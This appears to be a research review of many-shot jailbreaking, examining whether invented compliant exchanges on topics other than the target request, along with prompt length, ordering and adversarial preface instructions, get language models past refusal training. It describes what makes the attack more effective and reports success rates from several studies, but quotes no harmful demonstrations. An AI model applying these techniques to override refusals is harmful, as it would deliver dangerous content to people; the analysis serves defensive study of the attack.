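# Many-shot jailbreaking with demonstrations on topics other than the target's

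## The attack and the topic-mismatch experiment

Many-shot jailbreaking is a way of getting a large language model to answer a request that it would normally refuse. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant goes along with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Given enough of these exchanges, the model tends to continue the pattern and answer. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested the method on models from several developers. In one experiment, they checked whether the invented exchanges need to match the topic of the real request. Exchanges on other topics could also work if they covered several topics, but exchanges on a single other topic failed.

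The method depends on fitting many demonstrations into the prompt. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's public account of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). By April 2024, some models accepted a million tokens or more.

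Longer context windows allow more in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A model given a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will usually supply the French. The prompt has the form *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*ₙₑᵥᵥ, where each *x* is an input and each *y* is its answer, and the model produces the missing *y*. In many-shot jailbreaking, each *x* is a request and each *y* is a compliant answer. Each such pair is called a demonstration, or shot, and the real request at the end is the target query.

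Refusal training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that teach a model to decline harmful requests, is effective against a handful of demonstrations but not against hundreds. Anil and colleagues found that the attack failed on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 model, with five demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. For ordinary harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also improves with the number of examples according to a power law, which they take as some evidence that the attack works through in-context learning. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that success also rises with the number of harmful demonstrations on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5.

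Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier, shorter version of the attack in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, putting up to 20 harmful demonstrations before the target query. They picked the demonstrations at random from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful requests, and noted that these "may be irrelevant" to the target. Against GPT-4, the attack success rate, meaning the share of target queries that get a harmful answer instead of a refusal, was 1% with five demonstrations, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty. The attack therefore worked despite some mismatch of topic. The main experiments don't show how much the mismatch lowered the success rate, because they included no comparison with demonstrations on the target's own topic. Some demonstrations will also have matched the target's topic by chance, since the targets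 came from AdvBench too.

### The experiment on deception

Anil and colleagues tested mismatched demonstrations for a practical reason. The standard attack needs examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. They give the example of someone seeking help with a biological weapon, who presumably doesn't have good answers on the subject to paste into a prompt, and would need the model less if they did. If the demonstrations had to match the target, the attack would be weakest for the requests where success would do the most harm.

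Demonstrations come from a distribution *D*, and target queries from a distribution *D*\*. Most experiments in the paper assume *D* = *D*\*, so the final question is the same kind as those in the demonstrations. The mismatch experiment drops that assumption.

To build the dataset of requests, the researchers had a model without harmlessness training generate about 2,500 questions in each of four categories, starting from the usage policies of large AI companies. They read 200 questions from each category to confirm that a direct answer could do harm. The results cover violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The attack targeted Claude 2.0, which also classified the responses as refusals or potentially harmful answers. Given about a dozen hand-labelled examples, it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases.

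For the main test the target queries all came from the deception category, which takes in disinformation campaigns, fake reviews and fraudulent schemes, among other things. The researchers compared prompts of three kinds:

- matched demonstrations, from the deception category itself;
- narrow mismatched demonstrations, all from the discrimination category;
- diverse mismatched demonstrations, from every category except deception.

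Diverse mismatched demonstrations performed as well as matched ones, while narrow mismatched demonstrations were ineffective. Anil and colleagues plot both results as curves without giving the numbers, but they tabulate success with matched demonstrations, the baseline for the comparison.

| Matched demonstrations | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Violent or hateful content |
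|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.17% | 0.78% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| 16 | 5.86% | 1.95% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| 32 | 18.36% | 8.20% | 11.72% | 3.91% |
| 64 | 36.72% | 33.20% | 31.25% | 13.67% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 64.45% | 39.84% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 67.58% | 57.42% | 39.06% |

With eight demonstrations, almost no attacks work, whether or not the topics match, so the comparison is only informative at the higher counts in the table. At 205 demonstrations, the baseline success rate for deception is close to three in four. It is striking when a prompt with the same number of demonstrations, none of them involving deception, does about as well, and also when such a prompt fails.

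The experiment does not fully test the case that motivated it. The judge checked for refusal, so a response could count as harmful without being correct or useful. A mediocre plan can be enough for someone who wants to deceive people, but someone who wants technical knowledge needs a correct answer, and demonstrations on other subjects cannot supply facts that the model lacks.

### The other three targets

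The full recovery on deception queries in the main text is an exception. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues ran the diverse mismatched condition on all four categories, each time leaving out the category of the target query. Without matched demonstrations, they write, effectiveness "takes a hit on most domains", though it kept rising as they added demonstrations.

It is hard to tell how much the topic mismatch weakens the attack. The appendix again gives curves without numbers, and its four plots share one title that does not name the categories. The checklist that accompanies the paper lists, as one of the two most important limitations, that the attack is "occasionally not robust to distribution shifts" between the demonstrations and the final query. Someone who read only the main text would probably think the attack more robust.

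It is unclear why deception is the easy case. Claude 2.0's refusals may have been weaker there. Deception had the highest success rate with matched demonstrations at every length in the table except 128, and less relevant demonstrations may be enough to overcome weak refusals. The category is also broad. Its policy description covers invasion of privacy and passing off machine-written text as human, as well as scams and false information, so questions in other categories could easily border on it.

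Anil and colleagues also suggest that a long enough attack with diverse enough demonstrations could give a "universal" jailbreak. This is a conjecture, since they did not build such a prompt. In each of their tests the mixture left out one category of four, and all four came from the same kind of usage policy and the same question-writing procedure, so the omitted category was never very different from the rest. The best support for the idea is that the curves were still rising. If they continue to rise, an attacker could make up for the mismatch with a longer prompt. Wei and colleagues had already listed a similar advantage of their shorter attack, which is that one set of demonstrations could be used for many different requests.

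### Variety, closeness and form

The failure of the narrow prompts suggests that variety is the cause. Without that failure, the experiment would show only that demonstrations on other topics can work, which Wei and colleagues had more or less shown already. But the evidence for the failure comes from only one of the twelve pairings that four categories allow, discrimination demonstrations with deception targets. Anil and colleagues say that the qualitative pattern holds for most of the categories they tested, but the appendix they cite has no narrow condition, so it can support only the part of the pattern that concerns diverse demonstrations.

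Besides being more varied, the diverse prompts also had a better chance than the narrow ones of including a category close to the target. Smuggling, for example, usually involves deceiving somebody, unlike most arguments for a prejudice. The demonstrations about illegal goods may account for most of the diverse prompts' effect, and a prompt containing only those demonstrations might have worked just as well.

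The paper describes its categories inconsistently, which makes this harder to judge. The results list discrimination as one of the four, but the appendix on dataset generation lists "abusive or fraudulent content" in its place. If the mixture did include questions about fraud, it covered a topic very close to deception.

The two conditions may also differ in the form of their questions and answers. The appendix prints one randomly chosen question and answer for each of four categories. The discrimination question asks for a defence of a prejudiced opinion, and the answer is a short essay. The other three questions, including the one on deception, ask how to do something, and the answers are numbered steps. One example per category is weak evidence about thousands of questions. But if the examples are typical, the narrow prompts showed the model many opinion essays and then asked it how to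 do something, while the diverse prompts included many answers in steps. Learning from the context to answer in steps would then explain the difference between the two conditions just as well as learning to comply with anything.

A few more runs could have distinguished between these explanations. The most obvious is to test each remaining category alone against deception. Variety would be unnecessary if regulated goods alone matched the baseline, but the case for it would be strong if every category failed alone and the mixture worked. Testing two categories together would also help, since the experiment goes directly from one category to all the rest.

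Anil and colleagues measured the mismatch conditions by attack success rate. Elsewhere in the paper they prefer to track the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer, because it can rise while the success rate is still near zero. Even the matched baseline looked like a failure at eight demonstrations. A flat success rate near zero therefore doesn't show whether the narrow prompts had no effect or were slowly moving the model towards an answer that would have appeared with many more demonstrations.

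Chance is a smaller worry, at least for the main contrast. The paper gives no error bars, on the ground that trends across several datasets are worth more than great precision on one. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 target queries per entry. With that many independent queries, a success rate of 73% has a margin of error of five to six percentage points either way, and two such rates could differ by seven or eight points by chance. The true margin is probably wider, because the prompts are overlapping stretches of one shuffled list, so many of them share most of their demonstrations. Even so, noise could not make an attack with a baseline success rate near 70% appear to fail. It does weaken the claim that diverse mismatched demonstrations "recovered" the baseline, since it could hide a moderate loss.

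Outsiders cannot settle any of this by rerunning the experiment, because the data, code and model are private. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest later test, reported in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, on public datasets and open models. They found no consistent advantage for mixed topics over single ones.

### The HarmBench check

Anil and colleagues also tested the attack on HarmBench, a public benchmark that other researchers built to compare jailbreaks. A separate part of the team used its own code to run many-shot jailbreaking on the benchmark's 200 standard behaviours, again on Claude 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 demonstrations the attack success rate was 31%, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack on that model that needs no access to its internals. This is convincing evidence that the attack works outside the team's own dataset.

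The HarmBench runs are a much weaker check on the mismatch result because their standard prompts mixed demonstrations from the benchmark's six categories, including the target query's. A question about cybercrime could follow several demonstrations about cybercrime. In a second version, every demonstration came from the target's category, and some were repeated because HarmBench has too few distinct requests per category to fill a long prompt. This raised the success rate, mainly when there were few demonstrations. The authors conclude that matching "neither makes nor breaks the attack".

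According to the main text, these runs also replicated the finding that diversity in the prompt is important, but it is difficult to see how. The less diverse prompts did better, and no run used demonstrations from a single wrong category, which is the condition that failed in the original experiment. The comparison measures the benefit of matching demonstrations to the target's topic over using a mixture that may already contain some matched demonstrations. That benefit was modest and shrank as the prompts grew longer, which is consistent with the deception result.

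However, in the HarmBench data, the attack did worst in the categories with the fewest behaviours in the benchmark, which therefore appeared least often in the mixed prompts. Anil and colleagues mention this as a reason not to conclude that Claude 2.0 is especially robust in those categories. If the attack did worse there because the prompts contained too few matched demonstrations, then topic mattered more within the mixed prompts than the overall figure of 31% would suggest.

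## The view that varied demonstrations reveal a general willingness to comply

One explanation of the mismatch result is that the model uses the demonstrations as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, then answers the target query as that assistant would. A language model learns from text by many kinds of writer, and to continue a passage well it has to infer which kind wrote it. An assistant that has already helped with smuggling, threats and prejudice would probably help with anything, including deception, while one that has only defended prejudices may just be prejudiced.

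This view explains several results by assuming that the demonstrations establish a character. They needn't match the target's topic because they don't have to supply knowledge about it. Narrow demonstrations fail because they fit a character who complies only on those topics just as well as one who complies in general. A handful of demonstrations is too few because refusal training makes a refusing assistant so likely at the start that only a lot of evidence can make another character more likely.

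Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a general version of the idea, in which models learn to simulate diverse characters in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, and later training draws out and refines one of these, the Assistant. In related work, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) took text that a model had written in another role and measured how improbable it was under the model's default Assistant character. The text was very improbable at first and became less so only as evidence for the other role built up. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of the work by Marks and colleagues, leaves open whether the account will hold as later training becomes longer and more intensive.

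### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are three hypotheses about the assistant in the prompt: it refuses all harmful requests, it complies only with those about discrimination, or it complies with all of them. Their priors, the probabilities before any demonstrations, are 98.9%, 1% and 0.1%, so the narrow complier is ten times as likely as the general one. Suppose also that a compliant answer is ten times as probable from an assistant that complies on the topic as from one that refuses on it. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the demonstrations under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the posteriors.

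| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior after six demonstrations on discrimination | Posterior after two each on discrimination, violence and regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 98.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Complies on discrimination only | 1.0% | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| Complies on everything | 0.1% | 9.1% | 99.8% |

Six demonstrations on discrimination practically rule out the refusing assistant. The other two hypotheses fit every answer equally well, so the ratio between them stays at 10 to 1, and the chance of compliance on deception is about 1 in 11, however many more demonstrations on discrimination follow. Six varied demonstrations bring that chance close to 1, because the narrow complier should have refused four of them.

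The result depends on the 10 to 1 ratio. If the general complier were the likelier of the two, narrow demonstrations would work almost as well as varied ones. It isn't obvious which should be likelier, since many writers have a single prejudice or vice, but the villain who will do anything is also a stock character.

The example also leaves out the hypothesis that the assistant complies on everything except deception. This hypothesis fits the varied demonstrations exactly as well as general compliance does, so no number of them can rule it out. If its prior were a quarter of the general complier's, compliance on deception would level off at 80%. The view depends on such selective characters being rare. That is plausible on the whole, though a swindler who won't commit violence isn't hard to imagine, and such characters might explain why leaving out the target's category weakened the attack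 for most targets.

On this version of the view, narrow demonstrations raise compliance only up to a limit, which can be tested. In the example, they raise the chance of compliance on deception from 0.1% to 9.1% and no further. With a more lopsided ratio, the rise would be too small to see in a success rate, but the probability of a harmful answer would still climb and then flatten. If that probability kept climbing with hundreds of narrow demonstrations, that would be evidence against this version of the view.

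### Fitting the learning curves

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. With two hypotheses, the expected probability of the demonstrated behaviour after n examples is

p(n) = (ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn))

Here ρ₁ is the prior of the behaviour shown in the examples and ρ₂ is the prior of the alternative. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that these two hypotheses assign to an example, and K measures how much the model learns from each example. As the number of examples n grows, the terms with the larger P dominate, so a low prior delays the change in behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

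Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using reasoning benchmarks, personality questions and a many-shot jailbreaking set that they built from HarmBench. They also compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has had only pre-training, with the Instruct version, which Meta also trained to follow instructions and behave safely. The Instruct version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but its posterior still reached a ceiling as the examples accumulated. They take this as evidence that alignment training changes the prior and leaves the model just as able to learn the behaviour from context.

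If so, refusal training makes the general complier rare without removing it, as the view requires. Their experiments on small models trained from scratch on synthetic data suggest that this may depend on the amount of training. A little further training on one favoured source mostly shifted the prior. Longer training also degraded the models' knowledge of the other sources, though larger models needed more training before this happened.

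The fit is only modest support. On the seven models, the Bayesian formula and two of the three non-Bayesian formulas each had an average error of about 16% of the mean value, and the third non-Bayesian formula had 17%. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula was the best at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%, but that comparison used the synthetic data. Arora and colleagues say they have not proven that language models are Bayesian learners.

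A stronger test is to change the prior directly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) did this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards or away from a trait. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist would. If steering changes the prior and demonstrations supply evidence, their effects should add up in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of one hypothesis against another), and they did. For steering strengths that the researchers left out when fitting this additive formula, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula also predicted how many demonstrations it would take for the model to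 adopt the persona.

So demonstrations do seem to behave like evidence, but neither paper tests whether evidence from several topics is stronger than evidence from one. Arora and colleagues' formula treats all the examples in a prompt as identical. Bigelow and colleagues compare one trait with its absence, so there is no narrower hypothesis for examples from a second topic to rule out.

### Two modes and a redundancy term

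Xu Zhang and three co-authors do deal with variety, in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They treat a model as a mixture of two latent modes, one safe and one harmful, where "latent" means that the mode shows only through the answers. The log-odds of the harmful mode are

L = L₀ + Σαᵢ − Σβⱼ − Σγᵢⱼ

The starting value L₀ reflects alignment training, which makes the harmful mode unlikely. Each harmful demonstration adds evidence α, and each benign one subtracts β. Each pair of harmful demonstrations also subtracts a redundancy penalty γ, which is larger when the two come from the same or similar categories. A logistic function then converts L into a probability.

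Zhang and colleagues clustered the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, as it responded to different prompts, and offered the results as evidence for the two modes. Two clusters fit the data better than one, three or four. This is weak support because refusals and harmful answers are very different texts, so a model that produces both could show two clusters regardless of what determines which one it produces.

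Their results on variety are more informative. These are the attack success rates for text prompts, with the rates without any demonstrations for comparison:

| Harm categories in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 10.81% | 21.49% |
| 1 | 26.15% | 43.50% |
| 2 | 31.25% | 49.54% |
| 4 | 35.69% | 53.08% |
| 8 | 41.92% | 58.56% |

According to the appendix, every prompt in this comparison had eight demonstrations, so the gain from one category to eight comes from spreading the demonstrations across more categories, not from adding more of them. The gain is 15 or 16 percentage points on both models. The standard deviations over five runs were between one and three points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

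However, Zhang and colleagues don't mention excluding the target's category from the demonstrations, which makes the gain hard to interpret. Their benchmark has 13 categories. If they chose among them at random, a one-category prompt had a 1 in 13 chance of including the target's category, and an eight-category prompt had an 8 in 13 chance. The average number of matched demonstrations would be the same either way, but with eight categories they would be spread across more prompts, with fewer in each. If a single matched demonstration has most of the effect of eight, spreading them out would raise the success rate even if variety itself had no effect.

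The conditions also favoured the attack more than those in the mismatch experiment. The demonstrations and target queries contained small adversarial perturbations, which are changes optimised to make a harmful answer more likely. The categories range from malware to unlicensed legal and financial advice, and models probably refuse requests for such advice less firmly. This may be why some attacks worked without any demonstrations.

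The results for demonstrations from a single category are a problem for this view. Eight such demonstrations about doubled the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B and more than doubled it on GPT-5.4, while far longer prompts about discrimination were ineffective on Claude 2.0 when the target request was about deception. Unless the single category was usually the target's own, narrow demonstrations carried over to other topics quite well.

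### Where the two-mode formula fails

The redundancy term has a flaw that only appears in longer prompts. Evidence grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but redundancy grows roughly with its square because it depends on pairs. Eight demonstrations make 28 pairs, and 205 make 20,910. The formula therefore implies that beyond some point each new demonstration weakens the attack.

The GPT-5.4 figures allow a rough estimate of where that point is. The estimate assumes that all demonstrations carry equal evidence, that only pairs within a category are redundant, and that the harmful mode always answers harmfully and the safe mode never does. Each demonstration then adds about 0.22 to the log-odds, and each redundant pair subtracts about 0.025. A single-category attack would be strongest at nine demonstrations, and with nineteen it would be weaker than with none.

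Real attacks don't show this downturn. Anil and colleagues drew their matched demonstrations from one category, where redundancy should be greatest, and success was still rising at 205 demonstrations. On personality questions about a single trait, all five models they tested adopted the harmful behaviour by around 128 demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues never used more than twelve demonstrations, so they would not have seen a downturn. They checked an equation against held-out data, with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points, but that equation has no redundancy term, and the number of categories only adds to the log-odds.

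Bigelow and colleagues use a more sensible formula for diminishing returns, in which evidence grows as the number of demonstrations raised to a power below 1. Each demonstration then adds less than the one before but never subtracts. One could apply this discount separately within each topic, so that the first demonstration on a new topic counts in full. Fitted to the ends of the GPT-5.4 column, this version gives 30.2% for two categories and 35.3% for four, close to the measured 31.3% and 35.7%. The pairwise formula, fitted in the same way, gives 34.7% and 39.5%. The topic-by-topic discount is a guess, and two data points test it only weakly, but variety can evidently help even if repetition never does harm.

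The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that Zhang and colleagues assume the harmful mode is equally likely to produce a harmful answer to any target query. Their formula therefore doesn't depend on whether the demonstrations match the target, so leaving out the target's category should not weaken the attack. Varied demonstrations on other topics should even work better than matched ones, because they are less redundant. Anil and colleagues found that they worked equally well for deception and worse for most categories.

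The two-mode formula also can't explain why narrow demonstrations fail on other topics. Demonstrations about discrimination or deception each work on their own topic, so a single harmful mode gives no reason for the discrimination demonstrations to fail on deception. The worked example explained this failure with the hypothesis of an assistant that complies on one topic only, which the two-mode formula doesn't include.

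Both sets of results would fit an account in which harmful demonstrations increase a general willingness to comply as well as willingness on particular topics. Each demonstration would add to the general willingness, and would add more if its topic was new to the prompt. It would also add to willingness on its own topic and perhaps on closely related ones. Varied mismatched demonstrations would build up a large general willingness but none specific to the target. The general willingness would have been enough for deception, where Claude 2.0's refusals may have been weaker, but the lack of topic-specific willingness would have made a difference for the other targets. Narrow mismatched demonstrations would build up too little general willingness to overcome the refusals. On HarmBench, choosing demonstrations from the target's category helped most when there were few of them, which makes sense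 if general willingness takes many demonstrations to build up.

This account could fit almost any pattern of losses, so its agreement with four curves is weak evidence for it. It would gain support if the loss were largest for the categories that least resemble the rest.

### An attention head that averages

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues describe a toy model of in-context learning that suggests how a network might separate the two components. They built it to explain why power laws appear, and don't apply it to topics. The model centres on an attention head, a part of the network that moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones.

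In the toy model, the early layers gather the information about each demonstration at its last token. A single attention head in a middle layer then attends equally to all of these last tokens and takes the average of what it reads there. The remaining layers answer the target query using only the query and this average. If vᵢ is what the head reads from demonstration i, its output after n demonstrations is

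hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

With more demonstrations, random differences between them average out and hₙ approaches a fixed value. The expected success rate also approaches a limit, and its distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a power law. The start-of-text token can have a similar effect, because its share of the head's attention shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

The averaging could also cancel the topic-specific parts of the demonstrations, though this is an inference from the toy model and Anil and colleagues do not claim it. What the head reads from each demonstration can be split into a general part, which is the mean over all four categories, and a topic part, which is the remainder. If every demonstration is about discrimination, the topic parts are alike and the average keeps them at full strength. If the demonstrations come equally from the three categories other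 than deception, the topic parts largely cancel. The four topic parts sum to zero by definition, so the average of these three is minus one third of the deception part.

The later layers would then receive the general part with a slight push away from deception, which would explain why varied demonstrations work and why leaving out the target's category can weaken the attack. Explaining why the narrow prompts fail requires a further assumption, that a strong discrimination part causes the later layers to limit compliance to discrimination.

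Evidence that keeps accumulating will eventually overcome any prior, whereas an average levels off, so even a varied prompt has a ceiling, which may be well below 100%. Experiments could check for this difference, but the curves for Claude 2.0 are inconclusive because they were still rising at the longest prompts.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) offers another account that, like the averaging head, doesn't involve hypotheses about characters. In this account, the demonstrations act somewhat like fine-tuning. As their number grows, the internal representation of the target query drifts away from the region associated with refusal. This drift may be an alternative to the Bayesian account, or it may be how a change in belief looks inside the network. It would help to compare how far a deception query drifts under narrow and varied prompts of equal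 length, because a general willingness to comply should make it drift much further under the varied prompt.

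## The view that context length matters more than topic

Kim and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the length of the prompt, and that the topic of the demonstrations, and even their harmfulness, has little effect. They doubt the assumption, shared by all the accounts so far, that the demonstrations' harmful content changes the model's behaviour. If Kim and colleagues are right, variety wasn't the reason the diverse prompts in the deception experiment worked, and a model needn't infer anything about the assistant's character before it complies.

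The experiments compared six open models from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 series and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts ran to 128,000 tokens, about the most these models accept. Models had refused all 50 target queries when given no demonstrations. Each prompt was tested with its demonstrations in five random orders, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

The best evidence for this view comes from three sets of harmful demonstrations on mixed topics. The sets contain 128 long demonstrations, 512 medium-length ones and 2,048 short ones, and each fills the whole 128,000 tokens. On Llama-3.1-70B, the full prompts had success rates of 88%, 85% and 80%, so a sixteenfold difference in the number of demonstrations mattered little. Prompts half as long had rates of 3%, 4% and 31%. Success rates on Qwen2.5-7B jumped similarly between half and full length.

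This is less of a problem for the Bayesian account than it may seem, because a long harmful answer probably carries more evidence about the assistant than a short one. If evidence grows with the amount of harmful text, 128 long demonstrations could be worth as much as 2,048 short ones. The results with harmless demonstrations are a more serious challenge. Kim and colleagues also filled prompts with ordinary questions and answers, or with equal parts harmful and harmless, and report that these often did as well as harmful demonstrations alone. These are the success rates for the longest prompts:

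| Model | Harmful, mixed topics | Harmful, single topic (lowest to highest of six) | Half harmful, half harmless | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 43–100% | 68% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0–2% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4% | 0–8% | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 32–72% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 46–96% | 50% | 71% |

Long prompts on mixed topics worked well on only two of the six models. The two smaller Llama models refused almost everything after these prompts, although both complied more often after some much shorter ones. On most models, the success rate peaked with short prompts and then fell, and on some it rose again when the context window was almost full. This late rise may depend on how close the prompt is to the context limit rather than on its length.

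Content also mattered at this length. In prompts of nearly equal length, Llama-3.1-70B answered 85% of the targets after harmful demonstrations and 33% after harmless ones. Kim and colleagues write that harmless demonstrations worked better on the Llama models at all lengths, but their detailed results show the reverse for the longest prompts on the largest model. In shorter prompts, harmless demonstrations often did work better on these models, sometimes by a wide margin.

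### The instruction before the demonstrations

Part of the explanation may be an instruction that Kim and colleagues placed at the start of the prompt. They tried one safe instruction and two adversarial ones, which try to undermine refusals. For the main comparisons they used an adversarial one because it showed the rise and fall in success most clearly. On Qwen2.5-14B, that instruction succeeded about 36% of the time with no demonstrations.

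With the safe instruction, no model complied with more than 10% of the targets until the prompt reached its full length. At that point the success rate was 92% on Qwen2.5-7B, 78% on Llama-3.1-70B and 22% on Qwen2.5-14B, and it stayed below 5% on the other three. The adversarial instruction is therefore necessary for the early peak but not for the late rise. However, all of these prompts contained harmful demonstrations. Kim and colleagues don't report results for the safe instruction with harmless demonstrations, so they haven't shown that a long harmless prompt can overcome refusals by itself.

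Harmless demonstrations could still make an adversarial instruction more effective. They show an assistant that continues to help after the instruction instead of objecting to it, which may be evidence that this assistant accepts the instruction. On Llama-3.1-70B, a single harmless demonstration sharply raised the success rate, and the prompt was too short for length to explain the increase.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested length without harmful demonstrations. They gave models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and padded the prompts with other text. With 200,000 tokens of random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Grok 4 Fast also could no longer do harmless tasks at that length, so its lower refusal rate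 didn't make it more useful for harm. These results are hard to reconcile with any general tendency for length to weaken refusals.

The topic of the added text may matter even when the text is harmless. According to *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), long text related to a harmful request weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B much more than random text did.

### Whether the demonstrations have to be harmful

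In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed harmful and benign demonstrations in controlled proportions. In a benign demonstration, the assistant helpfully answers a harmless request. They put up to 128 demonstrations before each of 1,404 harmful queries from three public benchmarks and measured the share of responses that a classifier did not label as refusals.

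They set out three hypotheses about what a model learns from such a mixture, where N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of benign ones:

- Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns only that the assistant complies, whatever the request. Compliance depends on the sum N_b + N_h.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, compliance depends on N_h alone. The model already answers harmless requests, so further examples of this teach it nothing.
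- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter, but not equally. Benign demonstrations could raise compliance by making the model more cooperative in general, which Dai and Patel call amplification. They could also lower it by reinforcing the usual helpful and harmless assistant, which is dilution.

Kim and colleagues suggest that models pick up a general tendency to respond regardless of content, which is close to the total-count hypothesis. Dai and Patel tested that hypothesis by keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed and varying the harmful share from none to all. If harmful and benign demonstrations were interchangeable, compliance would have stayed flat. Instead, it generally rose with the harmful share on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, and the differences were significant at every total from 4 to 128. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, resisted throughout.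 The harmful share made a small but statistically significant difference for this model in the larger mixtures, though the difference disappeared with one of two alternative sources of benign demonstrations.

Dai and Patel then kept the number of harmful demonstrations fixed and added benign ones. They fitted the results with

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

where β₂ measures the effect of the benign demonstrations.

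| Model | Compliance without demonstrations | β₂ | Effect of benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | Lower compliance |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | Lower compliance |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | No significant effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | Slightly higher compliance |

According to the formula, 31 benign demonstrations roughly halve the odds of compliance on Gemma-4-31B and raise them by about 12% on GPT-OSS-20B. Adding them lengthens the prompt, so if length were the main influence, compliance should have risen on all four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance was about ten percentage points lower with a mixture of 48 benign and 16 harmful demonstrations than with no demonstrations.

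The order of the demonstrations also mattered. In prompts with 32 of each kind, compliance on the three susceptible models was 13 to 35 percentage points higher when the harmful ones came last than when they came first. Length can't explain this difference, because the prompts contained the same number of each kind.

The benign demonstrations came from general conversations, harmless questions that sound unsafe, or harmless rewrites of the harmful requests that kept their sentence structure. Changing the share of demonstrations that were harmful affected the three susceptible models in much the same way with each source, so differences in subject or style probably don't explain why harmful demonstrations had more effect than benign ones. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* also reports that, with the number of demonstrations fixed, jailbreak success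 rose with the harmful share on seven models, including GPT-5.4.

The simplest version of the Bayesian account predicts the result for OLMo-3.1-32B. Refusing and compliant assistants both answer harmless questions, so such answers aren't evidence for either. The account can explain the dilution on the Llama and Gemma models only if we also assume that a harmful character would be less likely to spend time on ordinary questions, which seems reasonable.

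Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo from successive stages of training, which its developers publish. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, benign demonstrations raised compliance with harmful requests (β₂ = +0.092). After preference optimization, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, the demonstrations no longer had a detectable effect, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. The general tendency that Kim and colleagues describe may therefore be real in some models and depend on how far their training has gone.

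Kim and colleagues also compared stages of training, with a different result. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B resisted harmless demonstrations, while the Instruct version was more vulnerable to them and less vulnerable to harmful ones than the base version was. Dai and Patel tested the same Instruct version and found that benign demonstrations made it refuse more. The most obvious reason for the disagreement is the adversarial instruction. Without it, harmless exchanges look like the model's ordinary work and should encourage its ordinary behaviour, including refusals. The targets also differed. Kim and colleagues kept only clearly harmful requests that models had refused, whereas Llama-3.1-8B answered a third of Dai and Patel's targets without any demonstrations.

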